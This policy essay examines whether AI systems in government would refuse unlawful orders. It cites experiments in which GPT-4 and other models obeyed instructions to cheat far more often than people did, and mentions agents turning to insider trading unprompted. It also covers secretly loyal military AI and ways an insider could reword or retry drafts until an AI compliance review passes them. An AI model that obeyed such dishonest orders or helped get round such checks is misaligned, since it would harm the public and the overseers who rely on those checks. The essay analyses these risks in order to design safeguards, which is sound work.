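The essay found that DOGE had saved little money and had few successful examples of automation. It dates from the months after Musk left, so it doesn't cover anything agencies adopted in 2026. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but still faced clear bottlenecks and remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Five agencies account for 52% of the AI uses that Government Executive reports. Officials at other agencies may so far have encountered AI mainly as a feature in their word processors.

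Robodebt shows why planned savings should not be taken as evidence of actual savings. The government expected the package that contained it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, which restored some of the labour that automation had removed. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) puts the eventual cost to the government at about A$565 million.

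The most dramatic American figure comes from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyses video. Rozenshtein says it lets 20 people do what used to take 2,000. He doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and the figure compares numbers of staff rather than hours, so it doesn't show how much sooner an order would take effect. If the figure is right, it matters more for secrecy than for speed. If each person has a 2% chance of disclosing a secret, as in the earlier examples, someone among 2,000 people would almost certainly talk, while the chance that someone among 20 would is about 33%. This comparison overstates the check that the larger staff provided, because an analyst who watches one camera's footage may not know what order she is helping to carry out.

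## Would AI systems refuse an unlawful order?

An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders would preserve part of the check that officials provide, even if it did their work in seconds. The most direct comparison of AI systems with people comes from experiments on cheating for money, in which the AI systems obeyed dishonest instructions about twice as often as people did. Companies can train their models to behave better, and some legal scholars want AI agents to put the law above their orders. But a government that dislikes a model's refusals can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

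### Cheating at dice and at tax

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people and AI systems do when somebody tells them to cheat. In the basic task, a participant watches ten die rolls in private, reports each number and earns one US cent per point reported. Somebody who rolls a two and reports a six earns four extra cents.

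The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report the rolls for them, then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The human agents and GPT-4 nearly always obeyed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the human agents complied with 42% of requests and GPT-4 with 93%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The human agents who refused gave up a bonus.

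In a second version, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. People complied with 26% of the requests to cheat fully, and GPT-4 complied with 61%. The researchers also gave the dice instructions to three other models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the fully dishonest ones, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The gap between people and machines remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so differences in wording didn't cause it.

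These figures are weak evidence of how often officials would refuse. A participant who refuses loses a small bonus, while an official may lose her job, so people probably refuse more often in the experiments than they would at work. The models also predate 2026, and nobody in the experiments gave a government order, so a current model might well respond differently to a deputy who wants forty grants cancelled.

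The models' greater caution about tax still hints at what makes a model refuse. Köbis and his co-authors think the models may have associated tax evasion with well-known ethical norms. If so, a model is more likely to refuse a request that resembles a familiar kind of wrongdoing, and less likely to refuse an unlawful grant cancellation, which looks like ordinary paperwork. The employees of Nixon's Special Services Staff had similar difficulty recognizing wrongdoing that looked like routine work.

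### Asking for cheating without saying so

People also cheated more when they could avoid spelling out what they wanted. About 95% were honest when they reported their own dice rolls, and about 75% were honest when they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll. That fell to about half when they chose a set of examples to train the machine on, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

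The dial weakens one of the protections in the grant case, where the deputy had to type the rule he actually wanted applied. If he can instead tell a system to favour grantees who "support the administration's priorities" and then approve the results he likes, the log may contain no unlawful instruction. This would be harder with a human programme official, because she would ask what he meant.

The researchers tried to make the models more honest by adding one of three messages. The mildest summarised values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic claim to hold, reminding the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting a roll was dishonest, and the strictest forbade misreporting under any circumstances. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's request.

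Most of the messages reduced cheating, and the outright ban at the end of the request worked best. GPT-4 usually refused to cheat at dice whichever message it received, but the messages were less effective on the three newer models. In the tax task, the message about that specific kind of dishonesty made no significant difference when it was in the system prompt.

The most effective safeguard was a ban on one particular act, attached to the request itself, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make government AI safe with a few general principles. In the grant case, the deputy writes the request and has no reason to forbid the system from punishing critics. The agency could add that ban automatically, but only if someone had foreseen this abuse.

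### An agent that puts the law above its orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose more broadly that AI agents be designed to obey human laws. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of laws, whether or not its principal wants it to. Such a system interprets the laws as a lawyer would and assumes that they apply to it as they would to a human.

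The assumption is necessary because software is not a legal person, so a law against signing false letters may not bind it. Hernandez Delgado's critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), explains that the proposal would give agents legal duties without the full rights of persons.

The set need not include every law. The post's author says in the comments that following all laws seems "both hard and unnecessary". A critic replies that few laws are worth building in, because a system that follows people's preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true if the user is law-abiding, but it fails when the user is a president who wants to punish his critics, since following his preferences means breaking the law.

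Which laws an agent obeys matters a great deal, though. An agent that obeyed the law on false statements but not the First Amendment could cancel all forty grants if its letters truthfully cited the criticism as the reason.

An agent loyal to its principal would make the list because the deputy asked for it. A law-following agent would refuse, but it would carry out a lawful order about shower heads, even a silly one. This behavior fits Kupor's view that a federal employee's job is to carry out the president's lawful choices. Much of the democratic objection to friction also doesn't apply to such an agent, because it has no policies of its own to pursue.

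### What the agent should do when it isn't sure

Lawyers often disagree about whether an order is lawful, so the agent needs a rule for when to refuse an order that might be unlawful. Let r be the probability that an order is unlawful, H the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, and L the harm of blocking a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm than complying when rH > (1 − r)L, or r > L / (L + H). If carrying out an unlawful order does 12 times as much harm as blocking a lawful one, the agent should refuse when r is above 1/13, or about 8%.

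Such a rule could lead to strange refusals. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with one of the researchers behind Forethought's coup report, the host Daniel Filan said he was only 90% sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. He called the example silly, but an agent that shared his doubt and refused everything with at least an 8% chance of being unlawful would refuse to pay Air Force pilots. The agent would have to consider how much harm each order could do, and the person giving the order would dispute its estimate.

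Davidson suggested that the agent could predict how Supreme Court judges would decide the question if they were acting in good faith. Without that condition, if the real judges joined a coup, an agent that followed its predictions of their rulings would join it too. Filan objected that good faith is hard to define. Davidson thought AI systems could work with loose terms like this, much as people do.

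A related problem is how much weight an agent should give the opinions of government lawyers. An agent that treats an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel as settling the law would have accepted Yoo's memos for as long as Ashcroft did. If it ignores such opinions, it will be overruling the executive branch's own legal advisers, and an administration will reasonably ask who gave software that authority. Davidson's test would let the agent treat the opinion as one argument among others, as a court probably would. Unlike a court, though, the agent may hear only the government's side.

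The agent can understand the law and still carry out an unlawful order if it is misled about the facts. The forty cancellations are unlawful because of the deputy's motive, which he can hide from the agent. If he says that the agency's priorities have changed and shows the agent a new policy document, it may correctly conclude that an agency can end grants for that reason, without knowing that the reason is false. An agent that relied on the Cabinet proposal for Robodebt would have been misled as Australia's ministers were.

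Law-following AI agents also cannot prevent the use of loopholes, which are legal by definition. O'Keefe (2026), one of the main advocates of law-following AI, accepts this in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which proposes requiring Congress to approve some uses of government AI. He describes a system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, finds thousands of unknown crimes and recommends prosecutions. A government could use it against opponents and leave allies alone. Each prosecution might be sound on its own, and defendants rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

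### When obeying the law is the wrong answer

Filan also worried that such agents might obey the law too strictly. The United States exists because some British subjects broke British law, and people in an authoritarian country may one day need to do something similar. Davidson accepted that even agents designed to follow the law in a careful way could make the status quo too hard to change.

Davidson imagined California illegally declaring independence with wide public support. Today the outcome would depend on a struggle in which soldiers and officials had to decide what to do. If AI ran the army, its designers would have settled in advance what it would do, perhaps without noticing. Davidson saw no way to avoid giving the systems some answer. He considered telling them to be wise in a constitutional crisis and weigh what is best for the future, instead of always following the letter of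 the law. But then the systems would have to make the sort of political judgments that a law-following design is supposed to avoid.

This objection is weaker for routine administration, because people can still revolt without a grants system's help. It is strongest for armies and police, where a leader who controlled lawmaking would also control what counted as legal for the machines. Davidson points out that current law might already permit military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief. A law-following robot would then obey the commander-in-chief until somebody changed the law.

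A government that operates an agent may also be able to rewrite its instructions, have it retrained or buy a different one. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that someone should verify that agents obey the law "even when instructed not to" before they are given government power. That check would have to be repeated after each change, because it covers only the version tested. The scholars in Lawfare ask whether military AI should have legal limits that commanders can't easily override, and how to stop an enemy from exploiting those limits. An enemy who knew what the system classified as an unlawful target could disguise his forces as one.

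### What developers promise, and the Pentagon's response

Developers already shape how their models behave through published documents called constitutions or model specifications. O'Keefe notes that these combine fixed rules, such as a ban on serious help with weapons that could cause mass casualties, with descriptions of good character that no legislature could easily write into law. Anthropic, for example, uses its constitution to ask Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. The experiments by Köbis and his co-authors are a reason not to assume that a model will act on its developer's stated values, although they tested an older Claude.

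Anthropic also put limits in its contracts, which led to the best-documented dispute between an AI company and a government over what a model will do. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic would not authorise the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

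The government's response went well beyond cancelling a contract. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence work. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

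The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April 2026: refused to suspend the designation |
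| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, two to one |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court had the same basic facts and record but concluded that the designation it reviewed resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*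 explains.

The appeals court's reasoning matters for any model that might refuse an order. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found this fear reasonable and did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did require it.

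The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivering it, but the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain the department. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain orders may therefore be giving the government a reason to exclude it. But the case was about limits that a company had chosen, and the court might view a model that refused only unlawful orders differently.

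On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

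### Whether a company should set the limits

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the appeals court's April order. He wrote, according to MeriTalk, that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Kupor makes the same objection to independent officials, and in some ways it is stronger against a supplier. Officials swear an oath to the Constitution, and Congress has protected their right to refuse illegal orders. Nobody elected or appointed Anthropic, and its policy applies to every copy of the model in every agency that accepts its terms.

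Anthropic's limits also applied whether or not a use was legal. A government might use autonomous weapons lawfully, and a company that refused to take part would then be opposing a lawful policy. Another company's limits could be worse. In the AXRP interview, Davidson accuses Elon Musk of changing the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views he likes. Relying on suppliers to restrain presidents means accepting that the suppliers may have their own political aims.

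However, Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation, so the department could read them, argue with them and buy another product. That makes the company more like a person who tells an employer in advance what she won't do than an official who quietly loses a file. Blanche's complaint would be much harder to answer if the company had hidden the limits in the model's training and the department had discovered them during an operation.

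The government is free to buy elsewhere, but that does not give it a right to ruin a supplier that says no. If it only wants a more obedient model, it has no need to stop defence contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Once it can punish a supplier this way, other suppliers have a reason to drop their limits on use before anyone asks, and those limits stop working as a check even where no dispute occurs.

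The dispute also shows how long a government may take to replace a model. Anthropic told the appeals court that the department was banning other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The department's deadline for ending its work with Anthropic was 30 September 2026, seven months after Hegseth's first directive. Seven months and two lawsuits is more friction than Schneier and Sanders's description suggests, though they may still be right that swapping an AI system will be much easier than replacing tens of thousands of people.

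A limit set by a company lasts only while the government needs that company. If the same limit were in a statute, it would have the authority of elected legislators, and a president couldn't escape it by changing suppliers.

### Unreliable models and principled ones

AI systems do not obey perfectly, so it seems an overstatement to say that automation removes a check. GPT-4 failed to carry out 39% of the fully dishonest tax requests. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Models can also do things nobody asked for. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents seeking profit turned to insider trading on their own.

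But an unreliable model is not much of a check. A principled refusal should be based on what is wrong with the order, hold up when the order is reworded or repeated, and not extend to lawful orders. A model that fails at random is as likely to block flood relief as an order to carry out a vendetta, and a model that exceeds its instructions could commit an abuse that nobody ordered.

The refusals that the government cited against Claude look more like unreliability than principle. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved them. It would have had little reason to do so if Claude had been refusing to break the law.

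An official can often get past random refusals by repeating the request. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful request 90% of the time, each attempt is independent, and nobody notices the refusals. A deputy who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once. If the model refuses 99% of the time, his chance is about 18% after 20 attempts and about 87% after 200. An official whose lawful request is refused by mistake will also try again, and she will usually succeed on the next attempt. Retrying therefore removes most of the protection that random refusals provide, as well as most of the inconvenience they cause.

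An official who refuses an order one day will probably remember why the next. An AI system could do something similar if it kept a record of refused requests and checked new ones against it, but the agency would have to want that feature.

### Many copies of one model

Copies of one AI model vary less than human officials do, because they have the same training and often the same instructions. Suppose an order needs three agents, who refuse at the rates found in the tax experiment (74% for people and 39% for GPT-4). If three people decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.26^3, or about 98%. For three copies of GPT-4, it is 1 − 0.61^3, or about 77%, if they decide independently, but only 39% if they all behave alike. The actual chance for the copies would be between 39% and 77%, because a model's answers vary a little and each copy would see a different part of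 the task.

Copies of a model also share blind spots. If the model fails to detect that a change in priorities is a pretext, every copy reviewing the forty grants will miss it. Among thirty people, one may know that the hospital's chief surgeon wrote an angry column the week before. Officials can all be wrong together too, as Ashcroft's department was, but in that case new people found the problem when they read the file.

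If every copy of a model refuses an order, a president has to change the model or buy another, which may take months and end up in court. But a mistaken refusal would be just as widespread. If a model wrongly classified flood grants as illegal, it could hold up every flood grant in the country at once, while an official who made the same mistake would hold up only the files on her desk. The Pentagon's fear of a refusal in the middle of an operation is reasonable, whatever its motives for punishing Anthropic.

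Davidson suggests using models from two companies. The models could examine each other for hidden loyalties, and one might control a military robot while the other could shut it down. A fault in one company's training would then be less likely to affect both models. Whether this also makes refusal more likely depends on how the government chooses its suppliers. If five companies offer models and one model refuses to help punish critics, the government can find this out with a few test requests and buy from two of the other four companies. In a similar situation on a small scale, Köbis and his co-authors found that people who could choose an agent after seeing its past reports of dice rolls preferred dishonest agents.

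A model's refusal also stops an order only if the order can't be carried out without that model. Davidson argues that a leader might need only 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to him if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. That 90% would refuse to help with the coup but would not resist it. In the grant case, the deputy could have the list made by a model the agency hasn't bought, even if every model it has bought refused.

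## What could replace the check that officials provide?

If a leader can choose a model that obeys him, a government that automates officials' work needs checks outside the model. One option is automated compliance review, in which software tests each proposed action against the law and the agency's rules before anyone carries it out. This would take seconds instead of the fourteen days that legal review took in the grant example. But if the software always gives the same answer to the same proposal, people can learn how to get past it.

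### A review that insiders can learn to pass

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Language models produce uncertain answers, so an agency that has to defend its decisions in court can't act on them without adding fixed thresholds, rules for exceptions, standard reasons and records. In the grant agency, for example, software might score each proposed cancellation from 0 to 1 for compliance with the law. The agency could let any proposal above 0.8 pass, flag any below 0.4, and send the rest to a lawyer.

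A review would flag a proposal to cancel grants because the recipients criticised the president, but it might pass one that cites a change in priorities. Peterson sorts government actions into the clearly permissible, the clearly impermissible and a contested group in between. He worries mainly about abuse in the contested group, where a leader can weaken the limits on his own power through steps that each pass review. A government may build the review in good faith, then lose an election and leave it to a successor who wants to use it to approve such steps.

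Three quantities describe what the successor inherits. Scale, x, is the share of official decisions that go through the AI-assisted review. Codification, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agency has replaced case-by-case judgment with fixed, repeatable and recorded tests. Safeguards, r, are the institutions around the review, such as limits on how many proposals a leader can submit or courts that can quickly undo a bad decision.

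Systems that handle more decisions tend to need more codification. If an agency sends 100,000 decisions a year through the system and its lawyers can examine only 5,000, the band between the two thresholds can contain at most 5% of cases.

The successor gets past the review by having his staff reword a rejected action until a version passes, then carry out that version. Suppose each draft has a 4% chance of being both harmful enough to matter and acceptable to the reviewer, and a harmful action that passes has a 50% chance of lasting long enough to do its damage. Each draft then has a 2% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of 50 drafts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

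For the government as a whole, Peterson approximates the chance of at least one success as 1 − exp(−(μ0 + ηxs)). Here μ0 covers opportunities that exist without any standardised review, and η sets how much scale and codification add to them. He multiplies x by s because a larger system offers more places to try, and in a more codified system a trick that worked in one place is more likely to work in another. Better safeguards lower both μ0 and η.

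A leader can also break the law openly. If F0 is the chance that this succeeds, and the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

F = 1 − (1 − F0)·exp(−(μ0 + ηxs)).

F is the chance that an autocrat who takes office succeeds, meaning that courts, legislators and other overseers can no longer reliably stop or reverse what the executive does. If the chance of an autocrat taking office is 10%, an F of 30% means an overall risk of 3%.

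### Why more codification can raise the risk

Codification lowers F0 because written tests and records make open violations easier to detect and challenge. For illustration, let μ0 = 0.05, η = 1, x = 0.3 and F0 = 0.5·e^(−3s).

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds (F0) | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 12% | 33% |
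| 0.57 | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 31% |

As codification increases, the total risk falls by about half and then starts to rise. Extra codification helps as long as it reduces open abuse by more than it increases abuse that passes review. The two effects balance when −dF0/ds = (1 − F0)ηx. In this example the left side is 3F0 and the right side is 0.3(1 − F0), so they are equal when F0 has fallen to 1/11, at s ≈ 0.57. At s = 0, the benefit of slightly more codification is ten times the harm. At s = 1, the harm is about four times the benefit, because there is hardly any open abuse left to deter.

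A larger system reaches this turning point sooner. If x is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the risk starts rising at s ≈ 0.26, and full codification leaves it at 62%, higher than with no codification. This is a problem for a government whose large system can't run without a lot of codification.

Peterson separates auditability, which lets overseers trace and contest what an agency did, from standardisation, which lets insiders predict what will pass. In his model, auditability alone always helps, because it lowers F0 without affecting the other term, so he does not conclude that agencies should keep worse records. If the agency in the example had full auditability and no standardisation, F would be about 7% instead of 31%. A busy agency couldn't do without standardisation entirely, since its lawyers would have to examine every case. But it could log every draft for auditors without showing the deputy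 how close each one came to passing.

The rise in risk depends on two assumptions. The first is that codification has diminishing returns against open abuse, which seems reasonable because the first set of records probably exposes more abuse than the fifth. The second is that codification settles what the law allows more slowly than it makes the review easier to learn. Peterson accepts that clear rules could shrink the contested group, and he shows how to model this by multiplying ηxs by a factor that falls as s rises. If that factor were 1 − s in the example, F would keep falling, to about 7% at full codification. He expects many contested questions to remain because they come from disagreements about values. This argument is more convincing for free speech than for rules about late grant reports.

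Peterson doesn't estimate any of these quantities from data, and his graphs are schematic. The model can therefore show that more codification might raise the risk, but not whether any real agency has reached the point where it does. One of his predictions is that after a change of government, contested actions that still clear procedure should be more common where AI review covers more decisions and uses more stable tests. The effect should be weaker where AI only advises. To test this, researchers will need to study governments that automated their reviews and then changed hands.

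### What a replacement has to do

A replacement for officials' resistance should stop mainly unlawful acts. General slowness did this poorly. The replacement should also keep working when a president wants to get rid of it and add little delay, since speed is much of the reason to automate. The table gives a rough judgment of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Does it fall mainly on unlawful acts? | Does it survive a hostile executive? | How much does it delay lawful orders? |
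|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can submit drafts, and how many | Partly, since honest officials seldom need fifty drafts | Only if he can't change the access rules | A little |
| Evaluators independent of the people who carry out orders | Yes, if they see the real order | Poorly, if he can dismiss them | Some |
| Fast remedies | Yes | Fairly well, if he obeys judgments | Hardly at all |
| Approval by Congress before deployment | No, it screens systems and not orders | Fairly well, once it is law | A lot, but once per system |
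| Automatic reports to legislators or inspectors general | Yes | Depends on who receives them | Not at all |
| Several AI suppliers | Partly | Poorly, if he chooses them | A little |
| Waiting periods for irreversible acts | No, but they give courts time to be selective | Fairly well, if a statute sets them | By a fixed, known time |
| Human sign-off | Weakly | Poorly, if he can dismiss the signers | Depends on the time per case |

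### Safeguards around the reviewer

Separation of duties prevents the person who wants an action from running it through review as often as he likes. If the deputy in the earlier example gets 5 drafts instead of 50, his chance of success falls from 64% to about 10%. The limit is much less effective if he has a private copy of the reviewing software to practise on, so access to the software also has to be restricted.

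Independent evaluators make it harder for the deputy to turn what he learns from a review into a plan he can carry out. But Peterson points out that their independence can't be complete, because a review is useless if it doesn't predict what the agency would enforce. Honest officials also need to know why a proposal failed so that they can fix it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) proposes a safety office that can block the release of an AI system and doesn't report to the people trying to improve the system's performance figures. Niu wants to judge the office's independence by its record of delaying or stopping releases, which is a more useful test than its place on an organisation chart.

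A president can still dismiss evaluators who work for him, as Trump did with inspectors general and senior military lawyers in 2025. The Lawfare article leaves open whether an oversight body can see enough of the executive branch while staying independent of the president, especially as the Supreme Court gives presidents more control. A body that answers to Congress would be harder for a president to dismiss, but it could probably only inspect executive decisions, not block them.

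Fast remedies reduce the chance that a harmful action lasts long enough to matter. If that chance falls from 50% to 10% in the example with 50 drafts, the chance that at least one draft succeeds falls from 64% to about 18%. Courts are far from fast enough. The letters cancelling the humanities grants went out in April 2025, and the judge ruled against them thirteen months later. A remedy also has to stop the method that caused the harm, not just correct the individual case. Australia's appeals tribunal cancelled some Robodebt debts while the department went on raising others in the same way.

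Due process takes time, which limits how fast remedies can be. A promise to add safeguards after automating is also a poor substitute for having them first. Automation saves money quickly, while safeguards need new laws, independent staff and funding, and governments often build them only after a scandal. Peterson adds that a later government that wants to repair the system may rationally stop halfway, because rebuilding a large system costs more the further it goes.

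Using models from several suppliers could restore some of the variety that copies of one model lack. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that variety helps keep a civil service stable because officials with different moral outlooks correct each other. They also warn that a supplier on which a government depends could hold it to ransom or go bankrupt. But models from different companies can have the same faults. If two reviewing models each let through 4% of abusive drafts, and they err independently, 0.16% get past both. If the second lets through half of the drafts that the first misses, 2% get past both. Peterson cites research in which attacks that worked on one company's model sometimes worked on other companies' models.

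### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe would require the president to get Congress's permission before using AI in the areas where abuse is most dangerous. Congress would list these "Protected Use Cases", perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, and ban AI in them by default. To use a particular system, the president would send Congress a technical description, test results, planned safeguards, and rules on who may use it and for what. Congress could demand changes, then lift the ban for that system by passing an ordinary law. It could make the permission expire after a few years or lapse if the agency broke a condition. Testing and some narrow kinds of AI would have permission in advance, so that agencies could develop systems to show Congress.

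Congress could vet AI systems much as the Senate vets nominees to head departments. The Senate doesn't vet clerks, because one clerk can do only limited damage. But if a single AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the person in charge. Congress could also judge qualities that are hard to define in a statute, such as how a system behaves where the law has gaps and law-following AI offers no protection.

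One objection to the default ban is that a deadlocked Congress would block useful systems along with dangerous ones. O'Keefe thinks this concern is reasonable but expects automation to go disastrously without stronger oversight. He wants Congress to set up its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that members don't have to rely on the executive for information. Many checks that depend on Congress fail when it can't agree, but under the default ban, human officials would keep doing the work.

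The proposal is more vulnerable to a hostile president during passage and enforcement. A president who wants these systems can veto the ban, and if it becomes law anyway, he would control the prosecutors who enforce it. O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for suppliers and federal employees who wilfully break the ban, modelled on a law that forbids officials to spend money Congress hasn't appropriated. A president could tell suppliers that he won't enforce the ban, much as Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law. A cautious company might still refuse to supply the systems, because the next administration could prosecute it.

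Approval also comes before anyone knows what orders the system will receive. A president could use a carefully tested system for an unlawful purpose a year later, and Congress would then have to rely on the conditions it had attached to its approval. The grant case would probably fall outside the scheme, since cancelling grants is not among the uses O'Keefe suggests and he wants to leave many agencies alone.

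### Automatic reports

An AI agent that refuses an order may tell nobody, but its designers could design it to report the refusal. The scholars in Lawfare ask whether government AI could automatically report abuses to Congress, send committees updates in real time, or comply with subpoenas and court orders without waiting for an official to act. They also suggest that AI tools could help human whistleblowers send information anonymously. These ideas are still research questions rather than working designs.

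Reports have an advantage over vetoes because a false alarm doesn't block a lawful order. Suppose a system reviews 1,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful, and reports 90% of the unlawful ones and 5% of the lawful ones. A committee receives 67 reports, of which 18 are justified. Its staff waste time on the other 49, but all 980 lawful orders go ahead without delay.

The reports are useful only if someone wants to read them. Inspectors general may have been dismissed, and a committee chair from the president's party may ignore the reports. Sending them to the minority's staff as well would help, because the minority has a reason to look for problems. The agency could also switch the reporting off, so Congress would have to treat missing reports as a breach that ends the agency's permission to use the system. In a secret programme, the recipients would need security clearances and might not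 be able to tell the public what they found.

Automatic reports would matter more if automated governments tend to produce fewer visible scandals. Niu finds some evidence for this in a comparison of ten countries from 2016 to 2024. As a country put more of its services online, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there. Niu calls this a plausibility check, and 80 observations can't support much more than that. The countries may have had fewer failures or hidden them better, and he acknowledges that he can't tell which from his data.

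### Waiting periods

In the grant example, outsiders had a 39% chance of learning about the order and stopping it in time when people did all the work. Automating everything cut this to 0.2%. Suppose the agency automates everything, but a statute requires it to give each grantee thirty days' public notice and keep paying in the meantime. Nobody has to leak the order, because the grantees know about it from the start. If outsiders still take thirty days on average to stop the order, they have a 1 − e^(−1) chance of doing so in time, or about 63%. The whole process takes about 31 days, compared with 60 when officials did the work. So on these invented figures, a deliberate delay protects the grantees better than the officials did, and lawful cancellations also go through sooner.

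Most of the gain comes from the notice. If the agency waited thirty days but told nobody, and three insiders each had a 2% chance of disclosing the order, the chance of stopping it would be under 4%. Secret surveillance would not stay secret if the target were notified, so a law would have to send the notice to a court or a committee instead.

A waiting period delays lawful acts as much as unlawful ones, so it makes most sense for acts that nobody can undo, such as deporting someone. Lawmakers can sometimes also delay one act without delaying its opposite. For example, a rule could require a wait before the government stops payments but not before it makes them, so flood relief could still go out the same day.

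Emergency exceptions are the weak point. Some emergencies are real, but the scholars in Lawfare list the routine use of emergency declarations among the ways presidents have expanded their power. The law could let the president act immediately in an emergency if he tells Congress the same day, so that Congress would still get notice even though the action wasn't delayed.

Niu suggests using the time to improve the decision. Before approving a high-stakes action, an official would have to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down her reasons. He doubts that private organisations will adopt such pauses when they are competing on speed, so he looks to regulation and to the standards governments set when they buy software.

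### Whether human sign-off works

Laws on automated decisions commonly rely on a person to oversee the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and examines what must be true of the person for the oversight to be real. A common fear is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

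Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on how people use algorithmic advice in public decisions. In the first, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias, meaning that participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. These civil servants showed neither pattern, and the researchers suggest that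 the scandal had made them more alert to bias.

Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’* also trusted software selectively. They followed a mock predictive policing system when it agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining its recommendations did not change their trust in it. This helps if the officer's intuition is sound. But an official who already dislikes the president's critics may be persuaded by a system that recommends cancelling those critics' grants.

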